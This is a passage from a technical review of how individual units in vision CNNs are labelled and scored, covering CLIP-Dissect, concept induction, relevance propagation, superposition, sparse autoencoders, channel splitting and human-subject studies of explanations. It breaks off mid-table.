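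The result depends heavily on how one measures the match between a word and a channel. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, did poorly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the channel. Their preferred measure gives a word a higher score if it fits the strongly activating images and subtracts a penalty if it fits images in general. Without the penalty, a word like "picture" could score highest for every channel.

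CLIP-Dissect labelled all the channels in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested its accuracy on the output units of a scene classifier, where the right label is the class name. Of the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect named 58% exactly and Network Dissection 44%. These units are probably easier to label than hidden ones, because training pushes each of them to respond to one named class. For 500 randomly chosen hidden units, raters found the description a good match in 65.5% of cases on average.

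CLIP-Dissect can produce words that a fixed list would lack, such as "graduating" or "nursery", but it sometimes gives low-level channels overly sophisticated labels. MILAN, an alternative, generates free-form descriptions with a model trained on human captions for sets of strongly activating images. In Oikarinen and Weng's own comparison, MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong.

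### Concept induction

Concept induction looks for a logical description that separates the images that activate a unit from those that don't. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) used a new dataset, SUN2012, to repeat an earlier study by their research group. They trained an Inception-v3 to recognise ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 units of a fully connected layer.

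For each unit, images that produce at least 80% of its highest activation form the positive set, and images that produce at most 20% form the negative set. A program then uses human annotations of the objects in each image and a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia to search for an expression, such as "pillow and ceiling fan", that is true of the positive images and false of the negative ones. The expression's score, called coverage, is the share of these images that it classifies correctly.

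To check the labels, Sen Sarma and colleagues downloaded up to 100 images from Google for each label. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images in the main test set activated the unit. They confirmed the labels of 32 of the 64 units, compared with 19 in the earlier study, though the two studies used different networks and images. On images held back from this check, 29 of the 32 units responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to the others.

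The method therefore carries over to a second dataset, but the evidence for some of the "confirmed" labels is weak. A unit labelled "crosswalk" was active on 95% of the held-back crosswalk images and 23% of the images for other labels, which is a clear difference. A unit labelled "fence" was active on all the fence images, but also on 79% of the rest. Six units received the label "snowy mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the ten classes, so these labels may describe the class more than anything specific to the unit.

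### When a label fits only the strongest responses

Most of these methods rely on the images or regions that activate a unit most strongly, so the label they give may not fit the unit's weaker activations. In the worked example, the channel's top 0.5% of positions were mostly dogs. Suppose we lower the threshold to the top 5%, or 50,000 pixels, and only 6,000 of them show dogs. The other 44,000 might show carpets, dry grass and bears. "Dog" would then describe only 12% of the channel's responses, but its IoU would be 6,000/64,000 = 0.094, still above the cut-off.

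A label based on a unit's top images may not fit the image whose prediction is being explained, because the unit may be only moderately active on that image. If the unit's activation reaches 30 on its top images and 3 on this one, the label comes from responses ten times as strong. The unit may be responding to something else in this image, and later layers still receive that weaker response.

A label that is too general can also look perfect if one checks only the strongest responses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. The unit is active on images of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If one treats a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, recall is the share of activating images that the label covers, and precision is the share of covered images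 that activate the unit.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only the IoU picks out the right label.

Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images effectively measures recall. Network Dissection's 71% rating and CLIP-Dissect's 65.5% come from roughly this kind of test, so some of the accepted labels may be too general.

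Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests for 18 ways of scoring labels. They started with labels that fit a unit well. In one test, they made the label too specific by randomly deleting half of the images it covered. In the other, they made it too general by adding random images until it covered twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases, and they required it to do so for more than 90% of units.

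Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding images never lowered recall. Correlation passed when images were sampled evenly but failed when half of the sample came from the top activations, a common way to save computation.

Accuracy failed both tests, mostly because units tend to be active on few images. For a unit that is active on one image in a thousand, a label that applies to no images is 99.9% accurate. Coverage, the score used in concept induction, is the same measure as accuracy. With 10 positive and 90 negative images, an expression false of every image would have a coverage of 0.90. The values of 0.89 to 0.998 that Sen Sarma and colleagues report are therefore hard to judge without the numbers of positive and negative images. Their test with downloaded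 images is better evidence.

Random additions and deletions only crudely imitate real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test for general labels with real broader categories and got nearly identical results. They also checked how well each score separates right labels from wrong ones for units whose label is known, such as output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation uses the whole range of activations, whereas IoU first divides them into "active" and "inactive", which discards information about weaker responses.

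Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, for example, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Even a label that predicts a unit's activations perfectly doesn't show what the network uses the unit for.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), a method for finding images in which the network uses a channel. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network and assigns each unit a share of it.

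Ordinary LRP passes relevance back through all the channels at once, so its heat map mixes their effects. CRP produces a heat map for one chosen class and channel. It passes relevance back from the class's output to the channel's layer, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and passes the rest back to the pixels by the usual LRP rule. The heat map shows which parts of the image the channel's contribution to the class came from. If the LRP rule conserves relevance, the values in the map add up to the channel's total relevance for that class.

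One can also stop at the layer below and see which channels there receive the most relevance. Achtibat and colleagues examined a VGG16 channel they labelled "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the channel's relevance went mainly to lower-layer channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and colourful feathers. This is evidence for the label that the top images alone couldn't provide.

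One way to find out what a channel is for is to sort images by its relevance instead of its activation. The two orders can differ because a strong activation may have no effect on the output. Suppose units p and q feed a later unit that computes ReLU(p − q), and that this later unit is their only route to the output. Whenever q is at least as large as p, the later unit outputs zero, so p can be strongly active without affecting the output.

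| Image | p | q | ReLU(p − q) | Relevance of p, if the later unit's relevance equals its activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Image A activates p most strongly, but q cancels the effect, so p has no relevance there. Labeling p from its strongest activations therefore means looking at image A, even though image B better shows what the network uses p for.

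In one channel of a ResNet, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and their average relevance was only 0.111. For one strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547.

A channel's label can depend on whether it is based on activation or relevance. One channel in a VGG16 was most active on brightly coloured cars, and also on bananas and artichokes, but it was most relevant for the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the channel detects vehicles and coarse patterns, and that the network uses the pattern detector mainly for reptile scales. On the most relevant alligator image, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer. On its most activating image, an ambulance, it ranked 27th and accounted for 0.8% of the layer's absolute relevance.

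Another channel was most active on thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, but most relevant on images with writing, including watermarks. Both labels are reasonable, because "thin white lines" describes what activates the channel and "writing" describes how the network mostly uses it.

The order of images sorted by relevance depends on the class being explained and on the LRP rule, and some of these rules can assign relevance to units that have no effect on the output. Sorting by relevance also can't replace activations as a test of a unit's label. If a channel responds to snow in thousands of images without affecting their classification, the images with the highest relevance will not show this. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the most relevant and the most activating images.

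### Units that respond to something missing

All the methods so far look for something that is present in the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that a unit can also be more active because something is absent. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a given image, if adding the concept lowers its activation:

activation with the concept < activation without it

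A simple way for a network to make a concept suppress a unit is to give the unit a negative weight from another unit that detects the concept, and some other source of activation, such as a bias or a second concept. The unit is then active by default and becomes less active when the first concept is present.

Their first example comes from a model of motion detection in flies. Some neurons in a fly's brain respond to movement to the right and are inhibited by movement to the left. This lets the fly distinguish ordinary rightward motion from an approaching predator, which seems to expand in several directions at once. Hesse and colleagues built a small CNN that works similarly. It takes two consecutive video frames, and one of its outputs is

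left-to-right motion − right-to-left motion

On a clip with only left-to-right motion, Integrated Gradients highlighted that motion and nothing else. The patch that activated the output most also showed only left-to-right motion. Both results are correct, but someone who relied on them would label the output "left-to-right motion" and wrongly expect it to activate on a clip with motion in both directions.

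Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to the standard methods:

- Attribution methods usually explain the score for a class on images of that class, where the suppressing concept is normally missing. One should also explain the score for that class on images of other classes. A concept that suppresses the score can then appear, with a negative attribution.
- Feature visualisation usually looks for images or patches that maximise a unit's activation. One should also look for those that minimise it. For a ReLU unit, one has to use the value before the ReLU, which turns all negative values into the same zero.

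In the motion detector, both changes revealed the right-to-left motion. Attributions are noisy, so a negative attribution does not prove that a concept suppresses the unit. To check, one can insert the concept into an image and measure the unit's response again.

Hesse and colleagues did this on a large scale with ImageNet-trained networks. For every channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's average value.

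| Patch inserted | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that activates the channel most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| One that activates the channel least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the average far more than random ones did. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels of the VGG19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 channels of the ResNet-50.

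These counts are less surprising than they look. Almost any channel has some negative incoming weights, so some pattern will lower its value, and the definition doesn't require that pattern to be something a person could name. The test also averages over all positions and includes negative values, so a patch can lower the average by producing strongly negative values in its own corner, without weakening the channel's response to the original object. In the VGG19, a ReLU would then set those values to zero, so less suppression would reach later layers than the table suggests.

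A test on the ResNet-50's predictions gives a better idea of how much absences matter. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel in the same layer and pasted the eight patches that activate it least along the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing a different dog also adds evidence for that dog. When they kept every unit's activation from rising above its original value, so that the patches could only suppress, the prediction changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore has a measurable effect, but most of the changes in the first test came from what the patches added.

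The patterns that suppress a channel often seem to come from similar classes. One channel important for recognising border collies was suppressed by patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. A network that has to separate more than a hundred breeds could well benefit from this kind of evidence. Hesse and colleagues chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand to make each picture clearer, however, so the examples are only illustrations. In the full sets, some channels were suppressed by several different things.

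Absences can also matter when removing a bias. Some photographs of harmless skin lesions in the ISIC dataset contain coloured stickers, and networks can learn to use the stickers as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this problem by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch receives any attribution for the correct class, which is always "benign" for images with the patch. Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty on the patch's attribution for "malignant".

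| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant images only |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty for both classes | 81% | 59% |

With the usual penalty, the network had mostly stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign", but it still used the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one. The second penalty raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. On images without patches, the network then reached 81%, the same as one trained on unbiased data. A patch still made the network miss about half of the malignant lesions it would otherwise have recognised, although Hesse and colleagues take this match on images without patches as a sign that the bias is gone.

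## When a single neuron is the wrong thing to score

A unit's score and label correspond well if the unit responds to one thing, but many units respond to several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel of InceptionV1, an early Inception network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The channel is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things: synthesised images that activate it show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a shared pattern.

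If a channel responds to both car fronts and cats, and it contributes 3 to the "sports car" logit, the score doesn't show whether the channel responded to the front of a car or to a cat sitting next to it. Such polysemantic units also make it harder to trace how a network computes something. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

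### Why a layer might mix features

Olah and colleagues found a channel in InceptionV1 that cleanly detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car channel. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves channels. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can recover which one is present.

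A feature spread over several units corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of activations across the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition as representing more features than a layer has dimensions, which are its units here. A layer with n units has at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features that share a layer this way interfere with one another, because a feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of others that aren't.

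"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

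If five feature directions form a regular pentagon and only one feature is present, its two neighbours read 0.31 instead of 0, and the other two read −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, the absent feature reads 0.62, which is much harder to tell from a real signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore considers rare features natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

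Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. They also say that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with single units rather than spread across several.

Superposition is only one explanation for polysemantic units. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer can have enough units for all its features and still store them in directions that don't line up with individual units. A comment on the essay adds that a unit may seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't know.

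### Two features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, which store two features, p and q:

h₁ = p + q

h₂ = p − q

F = h₁ + h₂ = 2p

Let p measure how clearly the image shows a car, and let q give the direction the car faces, from 1 for left to −1 for right. Let F be the "car" logit. When p = 1, neither activation is ever negative, so a ReLU would leave both unchanged.

Both units respond to both features, but this isn't superposition. The directions for p and q, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, and one can recover the features exactly as p = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/2.

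Mirroring a photograph of a car facing left changes q from 1 to −1. The table gives the contributions, with a baseline of zero.

| Photograph | h₁ | h₂ | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car facing left (q = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Car facing right (q = −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All the credit moves from h₁ to h₂, although the output does not depend on q. A better attribution method wouldn't help, because the output is a plain sum, so gradient times activation, conductance, Shapley values and removing one unit at a time all give the same scores. The gradient is 1 for both units in both photographs, but you can tell from this that q has no effect only if you already know that q corresponds to raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount.

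The mistake comes from reading a unit's score as a feature's score. Someone who looked at the images that activate h₁ most would probably, and reasonably, label it "left-facing car". They might then conclude from h₁'s score of 2 that facing left counted as evidence for "car", when it contributed nothing.

The scores still correctly describe the effect of removing a unit. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0 in the first photograph and changes nothing in the second. But removing a unit can change both features instead of removing just one. If the car faces the camera, q is 0 and both units have an activation of 1. Setting h₁ to zero leaves activations of 0 and 1, the same as for p = 0.5 and q = −0.5. The ablation therefore halves the evidence for a car and also makes the network represent the car as turned partly to the right, which would affect any other output that uses q.

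In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which run through three layers before joining in channels that respond to both. Mirroring a photograph of a dog would presumably move much of the attribution from one pathway to the other, even if the logit hardly changed.

One can describe any hidden layer in other coordinates without changing what the network computes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) does this with a toy network of three hidden units, and one of the new directions has no effect on the output. A unit's score is therefore specific to one choice of coordinates.

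### Scoring all the channels at one position

If features are directions, one could treat all the channels at one position in the image as a single element. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, call this a pointwise feature vector. They show that scores for individual neurons don't determine a score for the vector.

In their example, two positions in an earlier layer, A and B, both contribute to a later vector with two channels. A contributes 1 to the first channel and −1 to the second, while B contributes 0.4 to each. Which position contributed more depends on how one combines the channels.

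| Rule | A (1, −1) | B (0.4, 0.4) | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0 | 0.8 | B |
| Add their absolute values | 2 | 0.8 | A |
| Add only the positive scores | 1 | 0.8 | A |

The attribution method provides the numbers in brackets but no rule for combining them. Kim and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in neuron scores when the question is about neurons. Adding complete scores has a clear meaning when they explain a single number, such as a logit. In the p and q example, the sum is 2 for both photographs. When the scores explain a vector, they have no single output to add up to.

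Their alternative defines a share for whole vectors from the start. It splits the later vector v into the parts that come from each earlier position and gives each part u the share

share = (u · v) / (v · v)

where the dot means multiplying matching channels and adding up the products. The shares add up to 1, and no separate rule is needed to combine the channels.

But the formula also involves a choice, to give more weight to channels with large values, and it fails the rescaling test. Suppose v is (3, 1), the sum of (3, 0) from one position and (0, 1) from another. Their shares are 9/10 and 1/10. If we rescale the second channel by a factor of 3, v becomes (3, 3) and each share becomes 1/2.

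### Concept directions and factorised activations

To find a direction for a concept such as stripes, researchers can collect images with and without stripes and train a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Researchers choose the label before finding the direction, but someone still has to check that the label fits, because the two sets of images may also differ in some other way. The method also needs example images and finds only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

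Combining units doesn't guarantee a single meaning either. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) warns that concept directions are likely to inherit polysemanticity from the units they combine, so its method starts from polysemantic units and looks for separate directions for their different meanings.

A direction's sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when the activations move along it. Its contribution, however, depends on which other directions we use to describe the layer. In the photograph of the left-facing car, the activations are (2, 0). Using the directions of p and q, we can write them as (1, 1) + (1, −1), and the contributions are 2 and 0. If we replace q's direction with (0, 1), the same activations are 2(1, 1) − 2(0, 1), and the contributions are 4 and −2. The contribution of (1, 1) doubles even though the direction itself is unchanged.

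Factorisation finds a set of directions at once, without labels. It puts the activation vectors from many images and positions into a table and approximates that table by the product of two smaller ones. One lists the directions, and the other lists how much of each is present at every position.

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) takes a related approach by learning a rotation of the layer. A rotation loses no information and could recover p and q exactly. But it can't produce more directions than the layer has channels, so it can't undo superposition. The user chooses how many directions should be interpretable, and the rest form an unlabeled residual.

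Kim and colleagues instead group similar activation vectors and use the average of each group as a direction. This makes it easy to look up the image patches that produced each direction, but a person still has to name what the patches have in common. Directions found by either method need both a score and a label.

All these methods assume that the direction determines the meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are the right unit. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 2022 paper found that scaling the activations of one InceptionV1 layer, which leaves their direction unchanged, changed the meaning in later layers.

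### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find more directions than a layer has units. It is a small second network that takes in a layer's activations x and tries to rebuild them from a few features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises having many features active at once or limits how many can be active.

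Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's activations at 10 positions in each ImageNet image. Each autoencoder processed 5 billion activation vectors in total. For each layer, Gorton shows an interpretable feature next to the most similar neuron. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer could miss.

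Some evidence suggests that sparse autoencoder features respond to more consistent sets of images than single neurons do. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, measured with another vision model. Autoencoders with more features had more high-scoring units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a ResNet-18 with an autoencoder of 16,384 features, of which 16 could be active at a time. It measured how many of a feature's top images belong to the same class, and a modified training loss raised this share. Like class selectivity, this measure penalises features that many classes share, such as wheels.

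In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from language models to vision models. A language model reads captions of image patches along with a feature's activation on each patch, then guesses what the feature detects. A language model uses this guess to predict the feature's activations on other images, and the feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A user study supported the method. The usual measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. The vision models were transformers, so CNNs might differ, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a sparse feature is interpretable.

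Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several papers that found the features unstable. In one, Paulo and Belrose report that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A score for feature 812 may therefore have no counterpart in the autoencoder's next training run, whereas the channels of a trained CNN are fixed.

The new features still need a score and a label, which Colin and colleagues obtained in separate steps. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that top images alone are not enough to support a label and that one should also change the feature and observe the result. The reconstruction is also only approximate, so complete scores must include an unlabeled error term that accounts for part of the output.

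### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

Another approach keeps the channel as the unit but separates the different things it responds to. It relies on the idea that a channel that responds to two unrelated things probably gets its input from different channels in each case.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) takes the 100 images that activate a unit most. For each image, it calculates how much every unit in the layer below contributes to that activation, using gradient times activation. It sorts the images into groups with similar contributions, usually two. Each group becomes a "virtual" neuron, and a new image goes to the group it matches best.

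In ResNets, this method separated images of lipstick from images of boars. The groups were more distinct, as measured with CLIP, than groups based on the activations of the whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the picture, so for a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they also vary with the aeroplanes and boats in the scene.

The method needs only a partial backward pass per image, but it has no built-in way to determine how many meanings a unit has. If it is set to produce two groups, it will split even a unit with a single meaning. Dreyer and colleagues did not test the groups on people.

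Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split the channel itself, in a pretrained network. They look for channels that contribute to two classes but get their input from different channels for each. In a ResNet-50, for example, channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. They replace such a channel with three new ones in an added layer:

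1. The first drops the inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
2. The second drops the inputs that matter mainly for digital clocks.
3. The third keeps only the inputs that the first two share.

Adding the first two channels counts the shared inputs twice, so the network subtracts the third. If the clock inputs add up to 4, the cauliflower inputs to 1 and the shared inputs to 2, the new channels are 6, 3 and 2. Then 6 + 3 − 2 = 7, which is the original value, so the network's output doesn't change.

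The table gives averages over all the channels they split in the last convolutional layer, as a share of the original channel's activation.

| Images of | First new channel | Second new channel | Third new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new channel therefore responds mainly to its own class. By construction, the first two minus the third should equal 100%, but these figures give 105% and 104%, so the third channel may do slightly more than the table shows.

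The procedure needs class labels, uses thresholds that Hesse and colleagues picked by hand, and handles only two concepts at a time. It can't detect when a channel mixes concepts within one class. The new channels still need scores, but with gradient times activation, their three scores add up to the old channel's score. The class names suggest labels for the new channels but don't establish what they detect, since a channel labeled "cauliflower" could detect the white florets or the green leaves.

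### Training channels to match classes

One can also build a CNN whose channels stay aligned with classes from the start. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) assign each channel in the last layer to one class, which gives each class about six channels in datasets with 100 classes. The raw score for a class is the plain average of its channels' maps. To keep a channel's role similar from layer to layer, layer L multiplies the previous activations by 1 − 1/L, then changes each value by at most 1/L.

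In the last layer, a channel's mean activation is proportional to its contribution to the raw class score. The weights of the average are fixed, so nobody can rescale a channel and compensate afterwards. This makes it safe to compare raw activations in that layer. Farvardin and Chapman also prove that averaging a class's maps gives exactly the Grad-CAM heat map for that class.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-18 trained in the same basic way and 83.4% for one trained with the usual recipe. The loss relative to the usual recipe is small, but the network has to be trained from scratch, so the method can't be used to explain an existing one. The method's maps also can't show evidence against a class.

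This design comes closest to supplying both the score and the label, but only in the last layer, and the label there is just a class name. One "stork" channel might respond to heads and another to legs, and finding out requires the usual labelling methods. Earlier channels can differ considerably from the ones they turn into, so they still need a separate score and label.

### The case for single units

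The claim that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units goes back at least to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For several networks, including a CNN trained on handwritten digits, it compared images that strongly activate single units with images that strongly activate random mixtures. In both cases, the images seemed to share recognisable properties, such as a diagonal stroke. But the comparison relied on visual inspection, and people are good at finding something in common among a few images.

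The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues is better evidence because it measured the match with labelled regions. Rotating the layer cut the number of recognised concepts by 80%, and when they rotated it gradually, the number fell as the rotation increased. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared the best single unit for a concept with the best direction from a randomly rotated layer. For most concepts, the single unit matched better.

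The network also depends on the directions of its units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) randomly rotated layers of CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 and found that retraining could not undo the rotation. Accuracy fell about as much as if the layers up to the rotated one had never been trained.

Many units also seem to have a clear meaning. After thousands of hours studying them, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical unit, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. Besides looking at the images that most activate curve-detecting channels, they tested the channels on drawn curves at different angles, read the detection method from the weights, and set weights by hand to build detectors that behaved much like the originals. Colin and colleagues cite an automated comparison in which models differed mainly because of a minority of units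 that were very hard to interpret. This fits the view that polysemanticity is a serious problem for only some units.

However, most of these experiments compare units with random directions, which are a weak baseline. In the p and q example, a random direction would usually mix the two features too, so beating it is little evidence that the units are better than p and q. The experiments support starting with single units, which don't have to be searched for and are what one removes when pruning a network, but they don't rule out that a well-chosen direction could describe the same layer better.

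## What people can do with scores and labels

People who ask for an explanation of a network usually want to use it, for example to predict the network's next answer, find a misleading cue, repair a fault, or decide whether to rely on a result. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and be useless for another, so each task needs its own test, preferably one that compares people who have the explanation with people who don't.

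Few tests with people involve scores for hidden units. One exception is a study in which Achtibat and colleagues showed people heat maps for individual hidden channels. Most other studies used heat maps for the whole network, example photographs or synthesised images. Those studies are still relevant, because a score means little to most people until the unit has a label, and labels often come from such images.

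### Predicting how a unit will respond

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1. Ten participants saw images that activate a channel very strongly and others that activate it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthesised images. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people with experience of CNNs did no better than the others.

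The task was easy because the new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar test with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine models. With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80%, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. When the new photographs for two of the models came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples and almost to chance with synthesised images. This supports the earlier concern that a label based on a unit's top images may not fit its weaker responses.

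Even the scores on the easy version are inflated. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out the photograph that looked like the weakly activating examples. The original scores were 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer's gain is larger, at about 26 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

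Colin and colleagues designed their clicking task, described earlier, to avoid this problem. They analysed responses from 377 participants. All four large pretrained models they tested, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored lower than a transformer of the same size trained on labelled images. Performance on other visual tasks didn't predict which models people would find easier.

Synthesised images have improved since the first of these studies. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 174 participants in which images from a newer method, MACO, helped people predict unit responses better than the older kind did. Units in a vision transformer were again harder to interpret than those in a ResNet-50 or a VGG16.

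A harder test of understanding is to predict what happens when the image changes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each, and asked 323 people which copy would activate the unit more. Participants were right 60% of the time without examples, 67% with synthesised images and 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example. Examples therefore improved accuracy by only about 7 points, and synthesised images had no clear advantage, although their supporters expected them to isolate what causes a unit to respond.

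### Predicting the network's answer

Most users care about the network's answers rather than its units. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether pixel heat maps help people predict those answers. The 1,150 participants each worked on one of three tasks:

- telling huskies from wolves, with a network that relied on the background
- telling the leaves of two plant families apart, which is hard for non-experts
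- telling kit foxes from red foxes, using a selection of photographs of which the network got half wrong.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers on seven new images without maps. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions.

| Heat map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
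|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| A map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM improved predictions by 21 points when the network relied on the background, but no method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which part of an image the network used, but not what it used there. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know whether the network relied on their shape, colour or size. The maps did help less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, but there were only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could also explain this.

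This is a reason to label hidden units, since a label such as "pointed ears" would supply the missing information. But the study tested only pixel maps, so it doesn't show that such labels would have helped.

The study by Colin and colleagues also casts doubt on removal tests as a measure of usefulness. They measured how quickly the class score fell when they removed the pixels that a method ranked highest. This did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the least helpful methods did best on it. Similarly, the hidden-unit score that best predicts the effect of an ablation may not be the one that helps people most.

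### Finding a misleading cue

Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG16s, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. They showed participants an explanation of a prediction and asked whether the border had influenced it, with 25 people for each explanation method. One of the methods, CRP, traces a class score back through chosen channels. Participants in the CRP group saw heat maps for individual channels, along with images showing what each channel responds to.

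| Explanation | Recognised that the border mattered | Recognised that it didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
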